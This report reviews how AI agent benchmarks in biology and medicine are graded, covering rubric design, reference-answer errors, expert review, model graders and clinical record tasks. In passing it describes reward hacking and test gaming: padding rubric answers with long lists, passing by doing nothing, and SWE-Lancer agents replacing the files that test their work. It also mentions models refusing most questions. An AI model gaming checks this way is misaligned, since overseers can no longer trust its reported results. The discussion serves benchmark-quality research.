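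LatchBio's researchers accept a published claim as a reference answer only after they reproduce it from the data the agent will receive, have scientists review it, and read attempts by several models. For SpatialBench-Long, Diks and colleagues discarded many claims that did not reproduce reliably. The benchmark is therefore better protected than BixBench3 against errors in the source papers. The researchers concede that the fixed list of answers can still exclude a valid conclusion that nobody expected.

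| | BixBench3 | SpatialBench-Long | scBench-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Prescribed | Open | Open |
| What the grader scores | Data files | A scientific claim | A scientific claim |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Best result at launch | Average task score of 0.48 | 8 of 72 attempts passed (11.1%) | 16 of 63 attempts passed (25.4%) |

BixBench3 gives credit for each file, while an agent that gets most of a LatchBio answer right still fails, so LatchBio's lower scores do not prove that its tasks are harder. Agents were also unreliable. In scBench-Long, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed eight of the 21 tasks at least once but only two on all three attempts.

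The failures show problems that would mostly stay hidden if the task prescribed the analysis. In one scBench-Long task, the agent compares tumour cells attached to immune cells with tumour cells on their own. Some genes are more active in the attached cells. The data cannot show whether contact with the immune cells caused this, or whether cells that already had these genes switched on were more likely to attach. None of the 17 combinations of model and harness passed. Models often found plausible patterns but presented them as evidence of a cause. In another task, Diks and colleagues swapped two labels in the data to test whether agents would notice. Many models changed the result back to what textbook biology predicts, or only partly followed the data.

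To measure partial progress, Diks and colleagues also had language models score each run against a rubric of important analytical decisions. They did not use a program to grade these steps because they thought that specifying the steps to the agent could give away the solution. In scBench-Long, runs that passed averaged 75.9% on these rubrics, and runs that failed averaged 58.7%.

However, the rubric scores do not always agree with the accuracy of the final answers. On SpatialBench-Long, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 tied for the most correct answers, but Gemini's average rubric score was 46.5% and GPT-5.5's was about 63%. Diks and colleagues suspect a weakness in either the rubrics or the reference answers, and use the rubrics only to diagnose failures.

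## Scoring open answers with expert-written rubrics

Rubrics can also determine the score, as in LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026. The benchmark has 750 tasks from across the life sciences. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that 173 scientists wrote the tasks and 19,020 scoring criteria, about 25 per task.

Each task resembles a request that a scientist might send to a colleague, such as reviewing a flawed analysis or judging whether results in mice justify developing a drug. OpenAI surveyed practising scientists about the work they do most often and grouped their answers into seven kinds of work, from handling evidence to explaining findings. Every task writer had a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Fifty-three percent of the tasks need at least one attachment, and 37 tasks include links to web pages.

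### From criteria to a number

An automated grader checks the criteria one at a time. If criterion i is worth wᵢ points, and mᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the score is

score = (w₁m₁ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).

Liu and colleagues report two measures. The *normalised score* is the average of this fraction over all tasks, with each task weighted equally regardless of the length of its rubric. The *pass rate* is the share of responses that earn at least 70% of the points.

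In one published task, the model gets a map of gene activity measured at many small spots across a tumour slice from a patient with cervical cancer. It must sort the spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. These therapies attach to a particular protein on cancer cells, so a good target is common in the tumour and rare elsewhere.

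| Part of the rubric | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 30 | Finding two groups of tumour spots (10), one of cancer-associated fibroblasts (5) and one of other supporting tissue (5), and noting that no group consists of immune cells (10) |
| Targets | 21 | Naming the proteins F3, TROP2, HER2, NECTIN4 and HER3 (3 each), and giving four figures for F3 within set ranges (6 in total) |
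| Treatment | 25 | Proposing NECTIN4 and HER3 as targets for this patient (5 each), naming a drug against each (6 each), and warning that a common type of immunotherapy may work poorly (3) |

The published criteria total 76 points, so an answer needs 53.2 to pass. An answer with full marks for analysis and targets but none for treatment gets 51 points, or 67%, and fails.

However, the published rubric is incomplete. Liu and colleagues note that their example leaves out the criteria for figures on the other four targets. If those are also worth 6 points per target, the full rubric has 100 points and a pass mark of 70. The table shows how four hypothetical answers would score on the published and full rubrics. All four get full marks for analysis and, in the last column, for the figures on each target they name.

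| Rest of the answer | Published criteria (76 points) | Assumed full rubric (100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five targets, no treatment | 51 (67%), fails | 75 (75%), passes |
| Only NECTIN4 and HER3, with full marks for treatment | 61 (80%), passes | 73 (73%), passes |
| Only NECTIN4, with its drug and the warning | 47 (62%), fails | 53 (53%), fails |
| Only TROP2 and HER2, with the warning | 39 (51%), fails | 51 (51%), fails |

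The NECTIN4 answer follows the prompt, which allows a single recommendation, and picks one of the two targets the writer preferred, but it fails on both versions. It would pass both if it also listed the other four proteins as candidates before recommending NECTIN4.

### Rules for writing criteria

Liu and colleagues gave the writers six rules.

| Rule | What a criterion or rubric should do |
|---|---|
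| Specificity | Describe a concrete property of the answer |
| Atomicity | Test a single claim, calculation, decision or constraint |
| Evaluability | Allow a yes-or-no judgement from the answer alone |
| Grounding | Rest on the prompt, the attachments, accepted facts or expert consensus |
| Non-redundancy | Avoid counting a requirement twice, unless the second criterion covers a distinct aspect |
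| Operational usefulness | Reward answers that help with the decision at hand, beyond being correct |

The cancer rubric shows how hard these rules are to follow. One criterion combines two requirements, giving 6 points for suggesting the drug enfortumab vedotin while acknowledging that it is not yet an established treatment for cervical cancer. An answer that names the drug but omits the caveat presumably loses all 6 points. Two other criteria overlap, with 3 points for naming NECTIN4 as a potential target and 5 for naming it as a potential target for this patient. On the published criteria, a grader that credited one mention of NECTIN4 under both would raise the first answer in the table from 51 to 56 points, enough to pass.

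### Two kinds of expert review

Before a task entered the benchmark, reviewers checked that the prompt asked for everything the rubric rewarded, that the scientific claims had support, and that the task needed real judgement. They also corrected the language. The guidelines call for reasoning in several steps, but Liu and colleagues count only 79% of the tasks as needing more than one. Writers could revise a task as often as needed. Accepted tasks went through an average of six automated checks and at least two rounds of expert review.

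Reviewers also needed the expected answer to be either verifiably correct or agreed on by at least 90% of the experts in the field who reviewed it. With fewer than ten experts, that means all of them must agree, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many took part per task. The requirement should keep out one scientist's eccentric opinion. It probably also keeps out questions on which good scientists disagree, which are common in the uncertain work that LifeSciBench is meant to represent.

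After the tasks were finished, 453 other experts rated them. Nearly all had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years in their field.

| What the experts rated | Strongly agreed | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|
| The task reflects realistic work | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| It tests the right reasoning and skills | 86.4% | 98.1% |
| It rests on suitable evidence or consensus | 77.1% | 96.5% |
| It is a strong test item overall | 79.1% | 96.6% |

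(OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives 90.4% instead of 86.8% for strong agreement that the tasks are realistic, without explaining the difference.)

These ratings are good evidence that the tasks look like real work to people who do it, but weaker evidence that the rubric points are right, because the experts judged the tasks without attempting them. Liu and colleagues report no expert baseline, so nobody knows how many of the 25 or so criteria a specialist would think to mention.

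### What the models scored

In LifeSciBench, each model gets the prompt and attachments once and returns one final answer. It can browse the web freely, but it cannot ask the researcher a question, get feedback or change its plan after a new result. The benchmark therefore tests only part of what an agent does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real use nearly always involves several turns.

| Model | Normalised score | Pass rate |
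|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

OpenAI made both LifeSciBench and GPT-Rosalind, the model that leads it. OpenAI writes in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* that it designed the benchmark to measure and improve this model. A company that uses a benchmark to guide a model's development will tend to get a model that does well on it, even without training the model on the tasks. Liu and colleagues advise readers to keep OpenAI's role in mind.

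The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative than the one with rival companies' models, because OpenAI trained the June version of GPT-Rosalind from GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind earned 11% more points than GPT-5.5 but passed 40% more often. When many answers score just below the pass mark, a small gain in points produces a larger gain in the pass rate.

Both models did much worse on tasks with attachments. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the time on text-only tasks and 28.1% on tasks with attachments or links, while GPT-5.5 fell from 29.9% to 21.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to large files and complex figures, because a model has to extract evidence from them and then use it to make a decision. The tasks with attachments may also be harder in other ways, and the interface the evaluators gave each model for opening files could affect the results too.

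Scores also varied by the type of task and answer. GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of the time on translation tasks, which connect laboratory findings to patients, but 30.3% on analysis. It passed 24.0% of the time when the answer was an exact sequence or chemical structure and 14.8% when it was a number. OpenAI acknowledges that exact answers may face stricter grading, since a small error in calculation or format can make an answer fail. Grading may therefore partly explain these low pass rates, but a scientist ordering a piece of DNA also needs every letter to be right.

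Gemini 3.1 Pro came third overall but had the highest score of the five models on 214 tasks. It scored highest more often on some of the difficult tasks with exact outputs, such as sequences and structures.

On 171 tasks (22.8%), no model passed even once. Some of these tasks may be very hard, and others may have rubrics that require points no reader of the prompt would expect, but the published results don't show which are which.

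#### Scores since June

OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists LifeSciBench scores of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not specify whether these are normalised scores or pass rates. GPT-6 Astra is less than three points ahead of GPT-Rosalind's June result if they are normalised scores, but 24 points ahead if they are pass rates. A footnote calls the set "LifeSciBench Gold v1", so the tasks may not be exactly the same.

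The page has no scores for other companies' models. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in late October, covers a model that has since succeeded GPT-Rosalind.

### What rubrics capture

A rubric allows partial credit, unlike GeneBench-Pro's all-or-nothing grading. On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind averaged at least half the points on 109 tasks that it passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that such answers often contained the relevant evidence but missed a constraint, left a calculation unfinished or did not lead to a usable decision. Finishing some of these answers would be easier for a researcher than starting again.

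Partial credit can also make a model look more useful than it is. A cloning plan that earns half the points may be only half complete, or may fail at the first step. Reporting the pass rate as well partly guards against this.

Caveats and reasoning can matter as much as the conclusion. In the cancer task, naming enfortumab vedotin without mentioning that it is not an established treatment could mislead a doctor, and a program that only checked for the drug's name would miss the problem. Other tasks consist entirely of reasoning. In one, the model has to find what is wrong with the analysis in a study that used chemical marks on DNA to argue that a liver disease speeds up ageing. A good critique can't be reduced to a single number or label, so the criteria include specific points such as noticing that the method for estimating age was developed on blood, not liver.

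Because each criterion tests something narrow, researchers can also see where a model improved. GPT-Rosalind's largest gains over GPT-5.5 were in explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and critiquing work, at about 0.08 each on a scale from 0 to 1. It gained 0.001 on criteria for constructing an exact output.

### What points can reward by mistake

#### Long lists

Every criterion in Liu and colleagues' published examples adds points. Suppose a model could add another drug target to its answer, the target has a 30% chance of being correct, and a correct target earns 3 points. Adding it gains 0.9 points on average and cannot lose any, so the model scores best by listing as many targets as it can. If a wrong target lost 3 points, the same guess would lose 1.2 points on average (0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 3). Liu and colleagues allow criteria that penalise an answer, but they do not report how many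 there are.

Thirteen days after launching LifeSciBench, OpenAI promoted GeneBench-Pro's fixed numerical targets as a way to avoid the "verbosity effects" of ordinary rubric grading, along with differences caused by the choice of grading model. Another remedy is to correct for length, as OpenAI does with its medical benchmark HealthBench Professional. OpenAI mentions no such correction for LifeSciBench on the same page. This correction can penalise padding, but also answers that are long because the question is complicated.

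#### Weights

The points reflect the writer's opinion of what matters, and that opinion can decide whether an answer passes. The rubric for the liver study, which is published in full, has 11 criteria worth 68 points. One criterion gives 10 points for recommending a particular method of filtering out unreliable measurements. Another gives 12 for checking a column in the chip's documentation that lists each probe's design. An answer that meets only the other nine criteria gets 46 points, or 67.6%, and fails because the pass mark is 70%. A specialist may well consider the two missed criteria essential, but Liu and colleagues do not explain how writers chose the weights or why every task has the same pass mark. Koch and colleagues based BixBench3's pass mark, if loosely, on experts' ratings of real output files.

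A second complete rubric gives only 5 of its 72 points for the correct conclusion. The question describes an experiment in which researchers put human microglia, the immune cells of the brain, into mice with weakened immune systems. An antibody against PILRA, a protein that genetic evidence links to Alzheimer's disease, then reduced inflammation in the brain. The model has to decide whether this is enough evidence in living animals to support the antibody as a treatment. The correct answer is no, but a response that described every limitation and reached the opposite conclusion could score 93%.

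Six of that rubric's 11 criteria concern the immune system outside the brain, and together they are worth 36 points, half the total. An answer that overlooks this issue fails, however good the rest is. The six criteria cover different consequences, so they do not clearly break the rule against redundancy, but they make the score depend heavily on a single insight.

Some benchmarks avoid setting weights. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a Gamow Labs benchmark separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, uses 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task, tied to what a laboratory decided, and reports the share met. Counting criteria equally is also a judgement, since a minor detail then counts as much as the main decision. Weights matter less for an average over 750 tasks than for a single pass or fail, because an overvalued criterion in one rubric may offset an undervalued one in another.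 These errors would not cancel out if the rubric writers shared a preference, such as one for long lists of caveats.

#### Sound answers that nobody expected

A valid point earns no points if no criterion covers it. The PILRA prompt asks for the strength of the evidence as well as its limitations, but all 72 points are for limitations or the negative verdict. One strength of the evidence is that removing the PILRA gene and blocking the protein with the antibody had the same effects. An answer that explained why this agreement matters would gain no points for it.

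Review reduces this risk, since a second expert may think of an answer that the writer missed. The 90% agreement rule helps less, because experts can agree that every listed point is correct even when the list is incomplete. Broader criteria would allow more answers but leave more to the grader's judgement.

A program can score some designs better than a rubric can. The prompt for one published LifeSciBench cloning task specifies details such as the order of the DNA pieces and the length of the matching regions, so that the rubric can award points for particular sequences. The cloning simulation in LABBench2 would also pass other workable plans. No simulation can check a critique of a drug study, so a rubric may be the best option available for that task.

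#### Do rubric scores track correct answers?

The evidence is still limited. SpatialBench-Long found a mismatch between rubric scores and final answers, but those rubrics scored the steps of an analysis, so the finding does not apply directly to LifeSciBench.

GPT-Rosalind's pass rate on LifeSciBench was 10.4 points higher than GPT-5.5's. On GeneBench, where a program checks only the final values, OpenAI reports a gain of 1.2 points, from 20.4% to 21.6%. (GPT-5.5 scored 25.0% in the GeneBench paper, so the settings must have differed.) GPT-Rosalind may have improved mainly at interpreting evidence, which GeneBench tests less directly, or it may have learned to write the kind of thorough answer that meets many rubric criteria. The near-zero gain on exact constructions within LifeSciBench fits both explanations. Experts could help to separate them by judging the two models' answers without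 the rubric, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

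## How reliable expert review and model graders are

A LifeSciBench score depends on an expert's judgement of what a good answer should contain and a grader's judgement of whether a particular answer contains it. If the expert makes a mistake, the grader repeats that mistake for every system it scores.

### The jobs experts do

Expert review can take several forms, and some catch errors that others miss. An expert who reads a question alongside its answer may overlook an ambiguity that would be obvious to someone trying to solve it. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* describes such a case. SpatialBench has 159 short tasks on spatial biology data, and a program grades responses against fixed answers. LatchBio had independent experts attempt the tasks in two rounds and kept only 115 in a verified subset. Some of the tasks depended on analysis choices that the prompt did not mention.

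Having experts attempt the tasks can also test a rubric. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) introduces BiomniBench, which scores the steps of an analysis as well as its result. On the first 15 tasks, senior scientists from large drug companies scored 68.5, junior scientists 48.5, and Phylo's own agent, Biomni Lab, 65.0. The senior scientists lost points either because they often skip steps that matter or because the rubrics reward steps they reasonably consider unnecessary.

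| Job | Benchmarks | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| Write tasks | LABBench2, BioMysteryBench, LifeSciBench | Wrote questions from papers, from samples with a known answer, or from their own kind of work |
| Check tasks | BixBench, LABBench2, GeneBench-Pro, LifeSciBench | Approved, corrected or rejected drafts (in GeneBench-Pro, for 82 of the 129 final problems) |
| Write rubrics | LifeSciBench | Wrote 19,020 criteria |
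| Attempt tasks | LAB-Bench, BioMysteryBench, SpatialBench, BiomniBench | Solved tasks without seeing the answer |
| Set the pass mark | BixBench3 | Rated 25 output files |
| Grade outputs | BixBench3, LifeSciBench | Graded a sample only |
| Audit the grader | LifeSciBench | Scored a sample of answers with the same rubrics as the automated grader |

Programs and model graders do the rest of the scoring. In BioAgent Bench, for example, Fa and colleagues have a model compare the agent's files with the reference answer. Benchmarks automate scoring mainly because it takes so much work. Grading one answer from each of five models on every LifeSciBench task takes 95,100 judgements, or about 40 working weeks for one person at a minute each. Each new model would add another 19,020 judgements, ideally by the same people, because a stricter panel would make the new model look worse than its predecessors.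 An automated grader can apply the same rubric months later, although a model grader may still vary between runs.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Several groups have checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. It tests models on fixed questions rather than agents on research tasks, but its flaws are relevant to any benchmark that selects for difficulty. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe the selection process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a worked solution, and it went to review only if leading models failed it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked that the question followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution.

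Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the error rate, because models nearly always fail a question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose 4 of 100 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models solve 80 of the 96 sound ones but none of the faulty ones. The filter keeps 16 sound questions and all 4 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 4% to 20%.

*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, provides evidence of the same effect. Experts from 17 groups reviewed 40 of its multiple-choice questions without knowing which were hard for models. They recommended changing or removing 16 of the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly, but only five of the 20 that every model answered correctly.

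#### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that FutureHouse used independent experts and Crow, its own agent for searching scientific papers. They found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released 149 of the audited questions as a "Gold" set.

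The organisers replied with lower figures in the January 2026 paper. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, fixed the kinds of problems this exposed, and then repeated the process with another 200 questions. They estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, found about 18%. That figure rises to 25% if one expert's objection is enough to flag a question, and the organisers think this difference in counting is the main reason FutureHouse's number was higher.

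They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, so a literature search may not confirm them. Some multiple-choice questions also ask for the most plausible of the given options, while outside reviewers looked for evidence that the answer was right in general.

The two sides disagree mainly about how to judge whether an answer is correct. FutureHouse looked for support in published papers. In their own audits, the organisers discussed each objection with the auditor and the question's author until all three agreed. The author may know something the auditor does not, but also has a reason to defend the question, because contributors could win up to $5,000 and become co-authors of the paper. The true error rate for these subjects may well lie between the two estimates. Even if it is 18%, a system that always gave the scientifically correct answer would score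 only about 82%.

#### Checks of the other subjects

Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain, for example because specialists disagreed or the question relied on unstated assumptions. One chemistry question gave molecular masses that contradicted each other, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions.

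Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which is not scored. Faults in a question's wording or answer are more serious, and their frequency can be estimated from model scores. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only set (the overall gain of 9.95 points divided by the 38.04-point gain on the changed questions). Most other models' scores imply nearly the same share.

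Some caution is needed because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used models to help find faults and propose repairs. Some corrected answers may therefore favour the answers models already tend to give, which would exaggerate the gain.

### Rechecking BixBench

The same problem affects agent benchmarks. In February 2026 Phylo tested four agents on BixBench, and the best of them, Biomni Lab, got almost half the questions wrong. This did not match what users had told the company, so Phylo looked at the failures.

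Some of the answers that differed from the reference were real mistakes, such as confusing genes that had become more active with those that had become less active. Others came from ambiguous questions, such as one that asked about "benign" genetic variants without specifying whether "likely benign" ones counted. In other cases, the reference answer was wrong. One analyst had run DESeq2, a program that expects raw counts of gene activity, on already normalised data, and another had used a different file from the one named in the question.

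Phylo then sampled questions from the benchmark, removed some, and corrected the wording or answers of others. Several domain experts helped with the review, although Phylo does not say how many. The reviewers deliberately left some details for a competent analyst to fill in. Phylo published the result as BixBench-Verified-50, with a record of every change.

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 | Difference (points) |
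|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

Phylo attributes a meaningful part of the earlier failures to the benchmark. This is probably right, but the table cannot show how large that part is, because its two columns cover different sets of questions. Scores on the original versions of the same 50 questions would separate the effect of the corrections from that of the selection. Phylo also had a commercial interest in the result. The reviewers started from cases in which agents had failed, and the lead of Phylo's agent, Biomni Lab, over Claude Code grew from 12.7 to 23.4 points. Others can use the published list of changes to check whether the edits favoured Biomni Lab.

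The corrected set was soon nearly saturated. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports 92.0% for the company's agent, Axon. That score used multiple-choice grading and the majority answer from five runs, so it is not directly comparable with scores on open answers. Without the majority vote, Axon scored 89.2%.

*Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, a preprint from April 2026, reports an even higher score from tests of agents with "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. GPT-5.5 answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly, GPT-5.4 answered 44, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42. Only GPT-5.5 had web access, and the questions and answers were already public, so leakage could explain part of its lead. It also had an extra set of biology skills. Its one error may reflect another flaw in the benchmark, since the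 agent correctly calculated the correlations from the file it received.

### Testing a model grader against experts

A model grader usually has to accept the reference answer as correct. In Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o3-mini compares each system's final answer with the reference. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. These instructions keep the grading consistent, but a grader that follows them perfectly will reject a correct answer whenever the reference is wrong.

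To test the grader itself, researchers have experts score the same answers and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of judgements on which they agree, but it can be misleading when most answers pass. Suppose an expert and a model grader each check 100 rubric criteria:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Expert: not met | 8 | 12 | 20 |
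| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

They agree on 88 criteria. But if both had assigned their verdicts at random, with the same totals, they would still have agreed on 70.4% on average (0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The next table compares this grader with one that accepts every criterion without reading the answer.

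| Measure | Model grader | Grader that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88% | 80% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 for "met" and "not met" | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0 |

The useless grader does well on the first two measures but badly on kappa and on macro F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight.

Researchers often report the correlation between a grader's total scores and the experts', which shows whether the grader ranks answers in the same order as the experts. It does not show whether the grader scores answers too high, since adding ten points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

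OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, includes an early test of model graders against human graders. In the benchmark, agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, and a model grades the attempts against detailed rubrics. OpenAI compared several graders with human verdicts on a separate set of attempts. The best, based on o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83, which OpenAI considered good enough to stand in for a human grader. The rubrics cover machine-learning code and experiments, so the result may not hold for grading a critique of a drug study.

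#### How often experts agree with each other

A grader's agreement with one expert means little unless we know how often a second expert would agree with the first. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compares its grader's agreement with physicians to physicians' agreement with each other.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) shows that experts can disagree even on questions with definite answers. Physics PhD students reviewed 250 answers that automated grading had rejected on four benchmarks, to decide whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the answers and chose the same explanation for 140, or 71%. A third review settled the other 56.

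Kappa depends on how common each explanation was. If all three were equally common, 71% agreement gives a kappa of 0.57. If one accounted for 70% of the verdicts and the others for 15% each, kappa falls to 0.39. The students also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have raised agreement by leading some pairs to the same verdict.

#### LifeSciBench's missing figures

Liu and colleagues describe a suitable check of their automated grader. Independent experts scored a sample of answers with the same rubrics, and the researchers compared the experts' scores with the grader's by correlation, average error, and agreement on which answers passed. However, the paper reports neither the results nor the sample size, so readers cannot tell how far to trust the grader's scores.

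Agreement on which answers pass matters most, because small grading errors can have a large effect near the pass mark. Suppose an answer meets 18 of a rubric's 25 equally weighted criteria, or 72%. It should pass, since the pass mark is 70%. But if the grader has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each criterion, the answer has only about a 35% chance of passing. The average score is much less sensitive, and the same error rate would change GPT-Rosalind's average of 0.576 by about 0.015.

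### Known faults of model graders

Studies of general chatbot replies have found that model graders can favour long answers and answers from their own model or its relatives. A confident tone may also sway them. These findings are a reason for caution in science, but they do not show how large the effects are there. Such preferences have less influence on a grader that checks one specific criterion at a time, such as whether an answer names a certain protein, than on one that picks the better of two essays, though it can still give extra points to answers that contain long lists.

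The scientific leaderboards give no clear evidence that model graders favour models from their own company. The top model came from the same company as the grader on SciWorkBench and on AstaBench's research projects, but not on BioAgent Bench. Rankings alone cannot settle this, because the companies that make the best graders also make many of the best agents. Having a second company's model grade the same answers would be a better test.

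Some grading faults are much cruder. WebArena, a test of web browsing, includes questions that have no answer, and its model grader accepted an empty reply as correct, so an agent could pass these questions by doing nothing.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report the WebArena fault along with several others. They drew up a checklist with three parts:

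- **Task validity:** an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Designers should confirm that the reference answer is right, keep the agent away from it, and ideally supply a program that solves the task.
- **Outcome validity:** a passing result should mean that the agent really succeeded. For model graders, this requires evidence of accuracy, of consistency between runs, and of agreement with people. The grader should also resist attempts to trick it.
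- **Reporting:** designers should publish the data and code where possible, estimate the effect of known flaws, and give statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, mostly in software and computer use. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
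|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | On impossible requests, an agent passed if it left the database unchanged | An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o |
| WebArena | The grading accepted empty replies and ignored irrelevant extra text | Scores were 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could replace the files that tested their work | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
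| KernelBench | The tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | Scores were about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score on browser tasks was 28 points too low |

Several of these faults have parallels in science benchmarks. An agent with web access may find a reference answer, much as SWE-Lancer's agents could access the tests. A biological database, like the websites in OSWorld, can change after a question's author has looked up the answer.

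Science benchmarks meet parts of the checklist. BioMysteryBench's validation notebooks come close to the solving program the checklist recommends, while BixBench3 has no equivalent. LifeSciBench does not meet the requirement to show that its grader agrees with people.

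## Clinical agents: scoring record changes, diagnoses and advice

Clinical benchmarks have to define a correct answer differently from research benchmarks. A treatment plan can be right in every line and still endanger a patient by leaving out an urgent test. Two doctors can also choose different drugs and both give good care. Some benchmarks score the orders an agent places in a patient's record, while others score a diagnosis or written advice.

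### Orders in a simulated patient record

In *MedAgentBench*, Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) built a simulated hospital record system at Stanford. It holds about 785,000 entries, such as lab results and prescriptions, from the anonymized records of 100 real patients. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks that clinicians often do at a computer, such as looking up a result, recording a blood pressure, or ordering a test, drug or referral.

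The agent accesses the records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that most commercial record systems support. Each kind of entry has a fixed form, such as an Observation for a lab result or a MedicationRequest for a prescription. A GET request reads entries and a POST request submits a new one. Half of the tasks only require reading the record, and the other half may require changing it. The agent makes one request per round and has at most eight rounds.

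In one published task, the agent has to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if it is low. The prompt gives the drug's code and a dosing rule of 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 below the target of 3.5. If the latest result is 3.2, the agent should order 30 mEq.

1. The agent sends a GET request for the patient's potassium results, and the server returns them with their dates.
2. The agent picks the most recent value and calculates the dose. The result is 0.3 below the target, so the patient needs 30 mEq.
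3. The agent sends a POST request with a MedicationRequest that names the patient, drug and dose.
4. The harness replies that the order succeeded, and the agent ends the run.

However, the order never reaches the record. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, and Jiang and colleagues did not want to restart it after every task, so the MedAgentBench harness only checks that it can read the request and then reports success. A program then scores the contents of the request, rather than the final state of the record, using rules for that kind of task. For lookups, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer.

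The scoring rules are exact. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a medical model of the same name from the company Actava AI, gives an example in which the agent refers a patient to an orthopaedic surgeon. The grader requires the right code, patient and status, a structured note, and the priority "stat", meaning immediate. The model that Actava built Cura 1T on chose the right referral but scored zero because it marked the priority as "routine". Other failures are weaker evidence about clinical ability. One agent correctly reported that a patient's last HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 5.4%, but failed because it answered in a sentence and the grader expected only the number.

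In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 69.7%, passing 85.3% of the reading tasks but only 54.0% of the others. In July 2026 Chen and colleagues reported 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Their own model, Cura 1T, scored 94.0%, passing one more task than Opus 4.8.

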